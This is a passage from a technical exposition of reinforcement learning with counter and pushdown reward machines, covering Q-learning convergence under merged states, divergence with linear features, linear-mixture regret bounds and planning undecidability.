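| 0.1 | 1,111 | 2.01 | quit |

(The convergence theorems below require γ < 1. A discount factor just below 1 hardly changes these figures.)

Most learners usually take the action that currently looks better and try the other one occasionally, say 10% of the time. In this example, a learner that mostly continues collects data that make continuing look better, and the same is true of quitting. The policy it ends up with therefore depends on its initial Q-values and on chance early in training.

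The feedback can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose n is 1 in a quarter of the runs and 20 in the rest. While the learner mostly quits, it rarely gets far into a long stack, so 23% of its "continue" moves remove the last symbol. Because this fraction is above 1/7, continuing looks better. Once the learner mostly continues, it goes deep into the long stacks, the fraction drops to 5%, and quitting looks better again. The learner therefore never stops switching between the two policies.

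### When convergence is proved

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved that Q-learning on merged states converges if the agent explores in a fixed way. Their agent follows one policy throughout, which gives every action a positive probability in every state. The process under this policy must be ergodic, meaning that it settles into the same long-run frequencies from any start. For a group x of merged states, the limit satisfies

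Q(x,a) = Σ w(s|x) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(y|s,a) max Q(y,a′) ],

where w(s|x) is the fraction of the visits to group x that are visits to state s, r(s,a) is the expected reward, and p(y|s,a) is the probability of landing in group y. The weights w depend on the exploration policy, and so does the limit. Singh and colleagues point out that this does not happen with a full table.

*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) proves a more general theorem, with conditions on the data the learner receives. There must be finitely many views and actions, and the learner must update every Q-table entry infinitely often, with a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of visits to that entry. For each entry, the average reward and the frequency of each next view must converge. Q-learning then converges to the optimal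 values of an auxiliary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are those limits. The hidden part of the state can take infinitely many values, so the theorem can apply to an unbounded stack.

Whether it applies depends on the stack's behaviour. If exploration keeps emptying the stack at a steady long-run rate, the frequencies converge. If the stack drifts upwards, the agent sees the bottom marker only finitely often, and the entries for that view stop changing before they are accurate.

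Kara and Yüksel give an example in which a learner converges to a policy that is not optimal. A machine is either working or broken. A hidden fault breaks it and blocks any repair, and the fault tends to persist from one step to the next. A repair costs 1 and each step with a broken machine costs 1.5, with a discount factor of 0.7. A learner that sees only the machine's current condition learns to repair it as soon as it breaks, at an expected discounted cost of about 1.66. A learner that also sees the previous condition repairs the machine only after it has been broken for two steps in a row, which lowers the cost to about 1.59. Waiting helps because the fault is probably still there just after a breakdown, so a repair would probably fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends this line of results from tables to linear function approximation.

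These theorems establish that a limit exists, but it gives an optimal policy only if the states in each group are similar in the right way. If the stack test succeeds, the states in each group share the same optimal value. Substituting these values into the right-hand side of the limit equation makes each bracket equal the true Q*(s,a). For an optimal action, every term in the average is the group's optimal value, and for any other action, every term is lower. The equation has only one solution, so this is the limit, and it picks an optimal action under any exploration policy. Exploration affects only the entries for worse actions.

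In the run with n = 4, the states share an optimal action but their values range from 6 to 9, so this protection is missing. The maze also has unequal values, but its rewards protect the return trip. The machine gives −1 for a wrong step, after which nothing more can be earned, and 0 or 1 for a correct step. In the limit, the entry for the correct step cannot fall below zero, so it stays above the others under any exploration policy that satisfies the convergence conditions.

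Majeed and Hutter prove a stronger result under a stronger condition in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*. They require all histories that the agent cannot tell apart to have the same optimal Q-value for every action, including suboptimal ones. If rewards are bounded and the learner updates every entry infinitely often, Q-learning then converges to the true Q*, even with infinitely many hidden states and transition probabilities that keep changing. Each history has its own Bellman operator on the merged table, but every operator shrinks the distance to the same Q* to at most γ times its previous value, so convergence does not depend on the order in which histories occur or how the agent explores.

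Majeed and Hutter call the condition necessary as well as sufficient. This is correct for convergence to Q*, since one table entry cannot hold two different values, but Singh and colleagues had shown that convergence to some other limit is possible without it. The condition is also hard to meet. In one of Majeed and Hutter's test problems, the probability that the environment accepts the agent's input depends on the whole history of earlier inputs, and they chose rewards that cancel this effect exactly. Q-learning found the correct values. In quit-or-continue, the condition holds for k = 8, because with eight or more □'s quitting is always worth 3 and continuing is always worth 2.

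A different way to justify a limited view is to show that whatever the agent cannot see soon stops mattering. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, study a learner that treats its last N observations and actions as the state. (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent observes only partially.) The learner converges if exploration is ergodic, and its policy is nearly optimal if the process has filter stability. This means that two observers who start with different beliefs about the hidden state come to agree once they have seen the same recent observations. The loss is at most

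(2C/(1−γ)) · (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …),

where C is the largest cost per step and L_t measures the disagreement that remains after a window of N observations starting at step t. Under suitable conditions, the loss shrinks exponentially as N increases. The bound requires close agreement: with C = 1, γ = 0.9 and a constant disagreement L, it equals 200L, so L must be below 0.005 to guarantee a loss of less than 1.

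A stack is designed to prevent this kind of forgetting, so a symbol pushed at the first step can determine the reward a thousand steps later. If one observer believes the stack holds 10 □'s and another believes it holds 20, seeing nine removals brings their beliefs no closer together. A longer window helps only in tasks where the lower part of the stack has little influence on the best action.

Without such structure, finding the best top-k policy may be hard for any algorithm. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is NP-hard in general. It also reports that Q-learning often does badly under partial observation, while methods that optimize total reward more directly often do well.

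### Experiments with partial views

Varricchione and colleagues compared different views of the stack in several gridworlds and similar discrete tasks. Most of their agents used ordinary Q-learning, while others added counterfactual updates for every stack seen so far.

PaintWorld, from the earlier version, was designed to make lower symbols matter. The stack starts with one to five paint symbols, and the agent has to request enough soap to remove that many stains. Requesting i units carries a penalty of i/(i+1), so one request for four units has a penalty of 0.8, while two requests for two units have a total penalty of 1.33. The best choice is to request the exact amount needed at once. Five agents, which saw between one and five symbols, each trained for 500 episodes. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the agent that saw all five reached the optimum.

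In the A-B-C task (LetterEnv in the experiments), the ordinary Q-learning agent that saw only the top symbol learned much faster than the full-stack Q-learner and about as fast as the counterfactual agent with a counter. The two counterfactual stack agents, one with the top symbol and one with the full stack, learned fastest. The top symbol is enough for this task because the agent only needs to know whether any C's are still due. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that the top-symbol Q-learner learned faster than the full-stack one because its state space is smaller.

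The treasure mazes produced a larger gap:

| Agent | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, top symbol | learned | learned | learned |
| Q-learning, full stack | learned | failed | failed |
| Q-learning, counters | learned | failed | failed |
| Counterfactual, top symbol or full stack | unclear | failed | failed |
| Counterfactual, counters | failed | failed | failed |

The unclear result comes from a contradiction in the published paper. According to a figure caption, the counterfactual stack agents learned the smallest maze, but according to the main text they did not. Episodes also had a limit on real time, which the counterfactual agents reached because they had so many stacks to update. Their failures therefore reflect how much computation they needed and are little evidence of how much experience they would need. Varricchione and colleagues believe the full-stack Q-learner's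 problem was the size of its table, but they did not test this separately.

A harder version had several treasures. The agent first had to find a safe location, then bring back each treasure by retracing its path to that location, and finally retrace its original path to the exit. With longer episodes, the top-symbol Q-learner mastered both the 10×10 and the 20×20 maze, while the full-stack Q-learner mastered neither. Varricchione and colleagues again attribute this difference to table size.

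In DeliverWorld, an agent on a 20×20 grid has to visit a sequence of location types, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store. The stack holds this sequence. The agent can complete the deliveries by seeing only the top symbol, but there can be several locations of each type, and an agent that also sees the next type can choose a mall close to a clothing store. This experiment added hierarchical agents, in which a high-level policy chooses among small policies that see only the top symbol.

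With eight deliveries in both training and testing, all the counterfactual agents succeeded consistently, whether they saw one symbol, two or the full stack. The hierarchical agents that saw one or two symbols did too, but the one that saw the full stack was less reliable. Among the ordinary Q-learners, only the top-symbol agent succeeded. The full-stack agent stayed at the lowest possible score throughout, even though it is the only one of the three with a guarantee of optimality in the limit. The hierarchical agent with two symbols learned faster than the one with a single symbol, and Varricchione and colleagues believe this is because it could plan one delivery ahead.

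Varricchione and colleagues then trained agents with one or two visible symbols on four deliveries and tested them on eight. The counterfactual agents learned the longer task fairly quickly, and the hierarchical agents learned it by the end of training. The ordinary Q-learners were still improving but had not learned it by then, and the researchers conjecture that longer training would have been enough. A top-k table makes this transfer possible because its entries do not record the height of the stack. A full-stack agent trained on four deliveries would start the test with eight symbols on its stack, in a part of the table it had never updated.

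## Replacing the table with function approximation

A top-k table uses one entry for all stacks with the same top symbols. Function approximation takes this sharing further. The learner keeps a fixed number of parameters and computes the Q-value of every configuration from them. The simplest method is linear. The designer chooses d features, which are numbers φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a) that describe a state-action pair (s includes the machine's configuration). The estimate is

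Q_θ(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a),

and after a step from s to s′ with reward r, linear Q-learning updates all the parameters together:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max Q_θ(s′,a′) − Q_θ(s,a) ] φ(s,a).

A table is the special case with one feature per pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

The A-B-C task shows the possible gain. When the agent stands next to the C cell with c C's left to see, the correct Q-value of stepping onto the cell is γ^(2(c−1)). Suppose the designer uses this expression as the only feature, with a matching one for stepping off. With α = ½ and γ = 0.9, the first success moves θ from 0 to 0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 with one C left, 0.405 with two and 0.33 with three, and estimates for higher counts rise in the correct proportion too. In a table, the entries for two and three would still be zero. Later updates at higher counts do not change θ, because the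 feature already shrinks at the right rate, and each further success halves the remaining error.

This works because the designer knew the form of the answer. With other features, the table's guarantees can fail. The Bellman operator F still contracts, but FQ is usually not a combination of the chosen features. The learner must replace FQ with a nearby function that is, which can add more error than F removes. The entry-by-entry argument also fails, because an update at one configuration changes the estimates at others.

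### A counter on which Q-learning diverges

Suppose a machine never gives any reward and its counter rises from n to n+1 at every step. The true value is zero everywhere. Let the estimate at count n be θn, so that θ = 0 is exactly right. An update at level n gives

θ ← θ + αn [ γθ(n+1) − θn ] = θ · [ 1 + αn(γ(n+1) − n) ].

For n ≥ 1, the multiplier is above 1 whenever γ(n+1) > n, which means that n is below γ/(1−γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99. With α = 0.01, it takes these values:

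| Count n | Multiplier of θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 1.25 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.24 |
| 200 | −1.02 |
| 300 | −5.03 |

If θ is 1, the estimate at count 10 is 10 and the target is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so the learner increases θ. This also raises the estimate at count 11, which raises the next target. A hundred updates at count 10 multiply θ by about 5,000. A table would not have this problem, because raising the entry for 10 leaves the entry for 11 unchanged.

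At high counts, the update points in the right direction but can be too large. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example with a single state whose feature is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each update multiplies θ by −4. A small enough α prevents this in a finite process, but with an unbounded counter, every fixed α is too large at some count. Decreasing the learning rate does not help if the counter grows as fast as the rate falls. If the counter is at t on step t and the rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the multiplier drops below −1 at step 300 and its magnitude keeps growing.

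The low-count problem is a version of a classic example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Their example has two states, with features 1 and 2, and no rewards. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. This is the same counter, starting at 1 and capped at 2. An update at 1 multiplies θ by 1 + α(2γ−1), and an update at 2 multiplies it by 1 − 4α(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, θ grows on average if more than about 4% of the updates are at 1. An agent that follows the process visits 1 only once, so its estimates do not diverge. Baird's 1995 counterexample has seven states, no rewards and features that can represent the true values exactly. The parameters diverge when the updates are spread over all seven states but the policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh and stays there.

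### How the training counts decide the outcome

If the learner draws its counts from a fixed distribution, the average multiplier in the θn example is

1 + α( γE[n] − (1−γ)E[n²] ),

where E stands for the average over that distribution. For γ = 0.99, θ therefore grows on average whenever E[n²] is less than 99 times E[n].

Ordinary exploration can produce such a distribution. Suppose the agent has two actions, one that raises the counter and one that lowers it, and the reward is always zero. Let the estimate be θn for raising and 0 for lowering. The agent explores by raising with probability 0.4 and lowering with probability 0.6, so in the long run E[n] is 2 and E[n²] is 10. If θ is positive, the best estimate at the next count is θ(n+1), so each raise updates θ as before, multiplying it by 1 + 1.88α on average. Linear Q-learning therefore diverges on average, although every entry of a table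 would converge under the same conditions, with bounded rewards, a counter that keeps returning to zero and an agent that tries every action at every count infinitely often.

The cause is the maximum in the update. The agent mostly lowers the counter, but the update calculates the target as if the next action will raise it. A learner that only evaluates the exploration policy does not have this mismatch. Its next count n′ has the same long-run distribution as its current count n, so E[n·n′] cannot exceed E[n²], and discounting makes the average multiplier less than 1. Here E[n·n′] is 9.6 and E[n²] is 10, so the multiplier is 1 + α(0.99 × 9.6 − 10), or about 1 − 0.5α.

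Haque and Maguluri (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise*, prove a convergence rate for this kind of evaluation in infinite state spaces, using average reward instead of discounting. If the policy keeps the counter stable and high counts are rare enough, the features may grow like a power of n, and the mean squared error of the parameters falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Using a few features instead of a table helps here. Proofs for finite processes rely on the average update reducing every possible error by at least some fixed positive proportion, and with infinitely many states there may be no such proportion. With d features, the error has only d independent directions, and Haque and Maguluri show that the smallest proportion is again positive. Their result covers only a fixed policy. An agent that used it to improve its policy would have to make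 sure that each new policy also kept the counter stable.

### What is proved for linear Q-learning

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) states that convergence guarantees with linear features need extra structure in the process, the features or the sampling. An early theorem comes from *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), first presented by Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro in 2008. The theorem assumes bounded features, a compact state space and a fixed exploration policy that is uniformly ergodic, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades at the same rate wherever the process starts. A counter that falls by at most 1 per step needs at least n steps to return from n to 0, so it is not uniformly ergodic unless something else, such as a random restart, resets it.

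With one feature, the theorem also requires the feature's mean square under exploration to exceed γ² times its mean square when the agent takes the greedy action at the same counts. In the two-action example, the two sides are 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the condition fails. It would hold if the agent raised the counter more than 98% of the time, but then the counter would drift to infinity and have no long-run distribution.

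More recent results let the exploration policy change with the estimates. In 2024, Meyn proved that the parameters of linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound under one such policy, and Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. Their agent usually prefers actions with high estimates and picks a random action with a small probability ε. They scale the preference so that multiplying a large θ by a constant does not change the policy. With learning rates α/(t+t₀), the parameters then satisfy

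E‖θ_t‖² ≤ B₁‖θ₀‖² / (t+t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃

for all large enough t, where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants. The influence of the starting point disappears, but B₃ remains, so the bound allows θ to wander forever within a limited region.

Liu and colleagues assume finitely many states, and B₃ depends on their number and on the largest feature. Both are infinite for the θn counter. Replacing n with a bounded feature makes the largest feature finite, but there are still infinitely many states. This exploration policy works because a nearly greedy agent collects data that match the maximum in its targets. But in the two-action example with θ > 0, such an agent almost always raises the counter, so the counter again has no long-run distribution.

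They also ran their method on Baird's counterexample ten times, and the parameters stayed bounded over 1,500 steps. This is weak evidence if the code matches their description, in which every action leads to the seventh state, because the agent would stay there after its first step. In the usual version, one of the two actions sends the agent to one of the other six states, which creates the mismatch that makes the parameters diverge.

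Q-learning may still settle on a bad policy when its parameters stay bounded. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises cost. One of the two features is the true Q-function and the other is the Q-function for different costs, so the parameters (1, 0) give the true Q-function exactly. But with nearly greedy exploration, Q-learning has another stable limit near (0.01, 0.99). Mehta and Meyn ran it 500 times from a starting point between the two limits, and roughly half the runs went to each. With their numbers, the policy at the wrong limit has an expected discounted cost of 6.56 from one of the states, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy. Completely random exploration leads only to the correct limit in this example, but in their one-parameter examples a fixed random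 policy can make the parameters diverge or leave no solution. They suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the best policy.

Lee and Lim offer a test for convergence in finite processes. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a matrix that describes how an average update would change the error if that policy were greedy. If products of these matrices shrink exponentially in every order, the average updates converge to a unique solution. With a single parameter, the matrices are numbers. For the policy that always raises the counter, the number is 1 + 0.4 × 1.88α, or about 1 + 0.75α, which exceeds 1, so the two-action example fails the test. Failing does not prove divergence. One of Lee and Lim's examples, with the numbers 0.397 and −1.304, also fails but still converges, because the −1.304 applies only when the parameter is negative, and one such update makes the parameter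 positive, after which it shrinks. In the counter example, a positive θ stays positive and keeps growing.

A common repair is regularisation, which subtracts a small multiple of θ, say αλθ, at every step. For the counter, the average factor multiplying θ becomes 1 + α(0.75−λ), so λ = 1 would stop the growth on average. With zero rewards, the learner then finds the right answer, θ = 0. With other rewards, the limit depends on λ, and Mehta and Meyn note that the quality of the resulting policy is not well understood.

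Another repair is to compute the targets from an old copy of θ and update this copy only occasionally. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) compares this with fully refitting θ to the frozen targets by least squares, and its convergence proofs require the combined updates to contract. They do not contract in the two-action example. Each refit multiplies θ by

γE[n(n+1)] / E[n²] = 0.99 × 12 / 10 = 1.188.

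Adding a constant feature makes refitting converge. The target γθ(n+1) is then an exact combination of the features 1 and n, and after k refits an initial estimate of n becomes γᵏ(n+k). At count zero, this rises to about 37 after 99 refits, then falls back towards zero. A set of features is Bellman complete if F maps every linear combination of them to another. In this example that holds only while raising has an estimated value at least as high as lowering at every count, because otherwise the maximum has a kink that no straight line can fit. Even with both features, ordinary Q-learning on the same data diverges on average, at a rate of about 1.87α per raise. Lee and Lim warn that refitting can converge when Q-learning does not, and they give examples of this and of the reverse.

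The safest features divide the counts into bins and equal 1 in one bin and 0 elsewhere, which brings back a table of merged states. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, study this method on unbounded state spaces, with a final bin for everything outside a certain range. Q-learning converges under the same conditions as for other merged states. With enough bins, the learned values are as accurate as desired, provided that for some m > 1 and ρ > 0, every action satisfies

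E[|x′|ᵐ] ≤ (1−ρ)|x|ᵐ + b,

where x is the current state, x′ the next one and b a constant. A counter that falls by at most 1 per step violates this condition. At n = 1,000, even a certain drop reduces n² by only 0.2%, and the percentage goes to zero as n increases. Episodes that restart with some fixed probability at every step do satisfy it. But for a single counter, simply capping it has a better guarantee, because the error from a cap shrinks exponentially with the number of counter values, while Biçer and colleagues' bound falls more slowly than 1/M for M bins.

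### Regret bounds with features instead of states

Regret bounds for linear features usually assume a linear MDP. This is a process whose expected rewards are linear in the features and whose transition probabilities have the form

p(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)μ_d(s′),

for some unknown functions μ₁, …, μ_d. FQ is then a combination of the features for every Q, so the features are Bellman complete.

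An optimistic learner for a linear MDP estimates θ by least squares and adds a bonus for actions whose features it has rarely seen. Let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past steps. The bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). With one feature per state-action pair, this is 1/√(N+1) after N visits, almost the same as the widths in UCRL2. In general, if the feature vectors have length at most 1, the bonuses over T steps add up to at most

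√(2dT · ln(1+T/d))

times a constant factor. For ten features and a million steps, the square root is about 15,000, or 0.015 per step, even if the agent never sees the same state twice. LSVI-UCB, an algorithm by Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan, achieves a regret of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithms, in episodes of H steps. The number of states does not appear.

A process with an unbounded counter is not a linear MDP for any finite d. Its transition probabilities form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. In a linear MDP, this matrix is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so at most d of its rows can be linearly independent. If an action raises the counter from n to n+1, its row for count n has a 1 in column n+1 and zeros elsewhere. The rows for counts 0 to N each have their 1 in a different column, so they are linearly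 independent, which requires d ≥ N+1 for every N.

Making the transitions random does not avoid this problem. If an action raises the counter with probability 0.4 and lowers it with probability 0.6, the last non-zero entry in row n is still in column n+1, so the weights must again be zero, working down from the highest count. A stack needs even more features, because pushing a symbol turns the 2^ℓ stacks of height ℓ into 2^ℓ different stacks of height ℓ+1.

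A cap makes d finite, but d can still be large. If an episode has 100 steps and the counter can rise at each of them, d must be at least 100. LSVI-UCB's bound is then at least of order 10⁶·√T, which is below T only after more than 10¹² steps. Lin and Zhang's bound for known reward machines avoids this problem because it depends on the number of counter values only through a logarithm.

The one-parameter solution to the A-B-C task needed only a feature that matched Q*, not a linear MDP. This weaker property is not enough in general. Mehta and Meyn's process with two limits has it, and Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding an optimal policy can be NP-hard even when Q* is linear in the given features. The limit on independent rows does not apply to linear mixture models, which combine a few known transition models with unknown weights.

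### A neural network with a pushdown machine

The convergence theory is weaker still for neural networks, which learn their own features. The evidence for pushdown machines comes from the WaterWorld experiment by Varricchione and colleagues, in which an agent moves around a continuous area containing numbered balls. The agent first has to touch eight balls, numbered 2 to 9, and for each one the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto its stack. The agent then has to empty the stack by touching ball 0 when the top symbol is "even" and ball 1 when it is "odd". After each correct touch, the machine removes the top symbol and the ball moves to a random place.

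All three agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy network directly in small steps instead of choosing actions from Q-values. One agent had access to the machine and saw the top of its stack. Of the two without access, one used plain PPO and the other used a recurrent network that could learn to remember earlier events.

| Agent | 17×17 map | 20×20 map |
|---|---|---|
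| PPO with the machine | succeeded from the start, with a brief dip | succeeded consistently from episode 20 |
| Recurrent PPO | improved, but results varied widely | did not learn the task |
| Plain PPO | improved slightly near the end | did not learn the task |

This is good evidence that the machine's memory helps. The order of the even and odd balls determines the second half of the task, and the recurrent agent had to learn on its own to remember it. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that the machine was crucial in this domain.

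The experiment provides little evidence about unbounded memory, because the stack never holds more than eight symbols. Four of the balls are even and four are odd, so only 251 different stack contents can occur, and a finite reward machine with a few hundred states could give the same rewards. The experiment included no agent with such a machine and no agent that saw the whole stack, so the results do not show whether the stack itself was useful or whether any correct record of the past would have worked as well. A test with more balls than in training would show whether the policy still works at greater stack heights, but not whether training converges or how much reward the agent loses while it learns.

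## Learning the environment and planning over the unbounded memory

With unbounded memory, Q-learning has infinitely many values to store. A learner that knows the machine can instead store estimates of the environment's transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). These are the only unknowns, because the machine's response to each transition follows from rules that the designer wrote. With O environment states and A actions, there are at most O²A probabilities, however large the memory is. The 108-cell grid with four actions has at most 46,656, or 2,160 if each move can end in only five known cells.

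A model-based learner estimates these probabilities from experience and then computes a policy from them without needing more experience. In the earlier example with one environment state and a counter that drifted upwards, tabular Q-learning had a one in three chance of never finding a reward. The environment in that example always stays in its only state, so there is nothing to estimate, and a learner that knew the machine and the labels could work out before its first step that it should alternate between lowering and raising the counter.

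Lin and Zhang used finite machines to test the benefit of sharing estimates. In their task, a robot had to fetch an item in a small warehouse and deliver it, but the item was sometimes not ready. Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, had lower regret than the same kind of algorithm run on the whole product. The gap widened as the warehouse grew from 3×3 to 5×5 cells and the episodes from 9 to 15 steps, with 16 runs per setting.

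### The product as a linear mixture

A linear MDP cannot describe an unbounded counter with finitely many features, but a linear mixture model can. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines a linear mixture model as a process whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known transition rules, with unknown weights.

To write the product in this form, let c stand for the machine's whole configuration. For each environment state x, action b and next state y, define a rule φ that has the value

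φ_xby((s′,c′) | (s,c), a) = 1 if s = x, a = b, s′ = y and the label L(x,b,y) takes the machine from c to c′,

and 0 otherwise. The designer's description of the machine determines all these rules. The product's transition probabilities are then

P((s′,c′) | (s,c), a) = Σ p(y|x,b) · φ_xby((s′,c′) | (s,c), a),

where the sum runs over all triples (x,b,y). At most one term is not zero, and it equals p(s′|s,a). The weights are the environment's own probabilities, so d = O²A.

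In the A-B-C task, one of these rules describes stepping onto the C cell from one neighbouring cell. The rule lowers the count by one, whether from 3 to 2 or from 50 to 49, and a single weight, the probability that the step succeeds, covers every count. The features of a linear MDP describe only the current state and action, so they cannot express "one less than now" for all counts at once.

The known theorems apply only after two adjustments. First, they assume that the learner knows the reward for each state and action, but a reward machine's reward also depends on the next environment state. The product can record the reward in its state and give it one step later, which lengthens an episode by one step. Second, the rules must be rescaled. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) requires that the vector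 of d expected values that the rules assign to any function between 0 and 1 have length at most 1. Here up to O of its entries can equal 1, so its length can reach √O. Dividing the rules by √O and multiplying the weights by √O satisfies the requirement. The weight vector then has length at most O√A, or 216 for the grid, which affects the regret bound only through logarithms.

### Regret bounds that do not count configurations

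Ayoub and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL-VTR, applies the optimism of UCRL2 to the weight vectors and chooses a new one at the start of each episode. It judges which vectors fit the data in an unusual way. After a step from (s,c) with action a, it compares the value estimate at the state it reached with the average that a weight vector θ predicts,

Σ θ(s,a,y) · V(y, c_y),

where V is the current value estimate and c_y the configuration that follows if the environment moves to y. This prediction is linear in θ, so the learner can fit θ by least squares, and a step taken at one count improves the predictions for all counts.

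Ayoub and colleagues tested this method on river-swimming tasks with three to five states, in which the agent has to move against a current. It had lower regret than optimism with ordinary frequency counts. Fitting to values worked poorly when they replaced optimism with occasional random actions.

For K episodes of H steps, and T = HK steps in total, they prove a regret of order d√(H³K), leaving out logarithms. This equals dH√T. For the product of an environment and a known machine, it becomes

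O²A · H · √T.

The number of configurations does not appear in the bound, even inside a logarithm, because the confidence set contains vectors of O²A weights and the proof never has to treat each configuration separately.

For the grid and episodes of 100 steps, the bound is still about 4.7 million times √T, which drops below T only after some 20 trillion steps. The leading term of Lin and Zhang's bound, √(OAHT), is about 208√T before constants and logarithms. Their analysis relies on the learner seeing a next state for one particular pair at each step, while the general theory allows any d rules.

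Zhou and colleagues allow countably many states, so their analysis covers counters and stacks directly. They let the transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next. In this harder setting, they obtain a regret of order dH√T by giving less weight to noisier data, provided that d ≥ H and T is at least d⁴H² + d³H³. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound for all linear mixture models, except by logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the smaller bound for known reward machines, because the hardest cases in their proof have 2^(d−1) actions.

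A second algorithm of theirs, UCLK+, handles discounted rewards in a single run that never restarts. Its regret is of order

d√T / (1−γ)^1.5

when d is at least 1/(1−γ) and the run is long enough. This covers an unbounded counter with no cap and no episode length. UCRL-PRM, which learns the machine too and maximises average reward, has the product's diameter in its bound.

The regret bound for UCLK+ doesn't depend on the diameter because it uses a more forgiving kind of regret. At each step, this regret compares the learner's discounted future reward with the best possible from its current state. Suppose the only reward comes at count zero and γ = 0.9. From count 1,000, even the best policy earns almost no discounted reward, so a learner that has drifted that far adds almost nothing to its regret, whatever it does next. A learner can therefore have low regret while collecting very little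 reward.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends Thompson sampling to linear mixture models. In each episode, the learner plans for a single weight vector instead of searching a set of them. The analysis assumes finite state and action sets, and a counter or stack satisfies this assumption once the episode length is fixed and silent moves are bounded.

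If the rewards can change arbitrarily from episode to episode, the regret bound again depends on the number of states, S. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives the best known rate for linear mixture models in that setting as √(HSAT) + dS^(3/2)√(HT), which is infinite when there are infinitely many configurations. A fixed reward machine avoids this problem because the product's reward function stays the same across episodes.

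### The work left for the planner

All these regret bounds assume that the learner can compute the policy it is supposed to follow. Ayoub and colleagues say that optimistic planning is computationally intractable in general. Zhou and colleagues show that it is efficient if each rule is the product of a factor for the current state and action and a factor for the next state, and if the required sums can be computed quickly. But the transitions then have the form of a linear MDP, which rules out an unbounded counter.

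A single planning step still takes little computation, because the planner updates the value of one configuration by averaging over at most O next environment states. It is also easy to check that a weight vector gives valid probabilities, which only requires that O·A lists contain non-negative numbers and each add up to 1. Planning as a whole takes a lot of computation because of the number of configurations.

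For UCLK+ with γ = 0.9 and a million steps, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives 162 rounds of value iteration. In 162 steps, a counter that changes by at most 1 per step can reach at most 325 different counts from a given count, while a two-symbol stack that starts empty can reach about 10⁴⁹ different contents. Planning with one counter is therefore practical, even for a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, the earlier capped table for the grid has about 793,000 entries, and 917 rounds over it take about 730 million updates, none of which needs new experience.

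Planning can also come after estimation, as in Lin and Zhang's reward-free method. The agent takes each environment state in turn, treats reaching it as the only goal, and learns policies that visit it often. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from these, taking a random action in the target state. The planner adds no further error for a finite machine, because value iteration can solve the estimated model exactly. The same is true of a counter in episodes of fixed length.

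A discount factor can replace the fixed length. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) define an objective as a function that scores each infinite run. They prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute the score to any chosen accuracy. Such a program reads only a finite part of the run before it outputs a score, so two runs that agree for long enough have nearly equal scores. "Never enter the lava" lacks this property because a run can stay safe for any number of steps and fail on the next.

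The proof for discounted reward machines adds up the discounted rewards over a fixed number of the machine's steps and ignores all later rewards. It uses the finite number of machine states only to find the largest possible reward. Counter and pushdown machines also have bounded rewards, so the proof also works for them if the number of silent moves after each label has a known limit.

The algorithm in Yang and colleagues' proof is not meant for practical use. It turns the task into an ordinary one by treating each possible history as a state. On the grid, with γ = 0.9 and a cut-off at 66 steps, there are about 10¹⁷⁴ full-length histories. Their definition of PAC-learnable requires only that some finite number of samples is enough. The learner in the proof does not use the fact that all these histories share the same 46,656 probabilities.

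### A planning question that no algorithm can answer

With a stack, exact planning can be impossible as well as slow. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies recursive MDPs, in which component MDPs can call one another and a stack holds the unfinished calls. It proves that the threshold problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given number D. This holds even for proper processes, which end in finite expected time under every policy, and even if the planner knows every transition probability.

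The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and move to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the letter. By a classical result, no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some word takes it to its accepting state with probability above ½.

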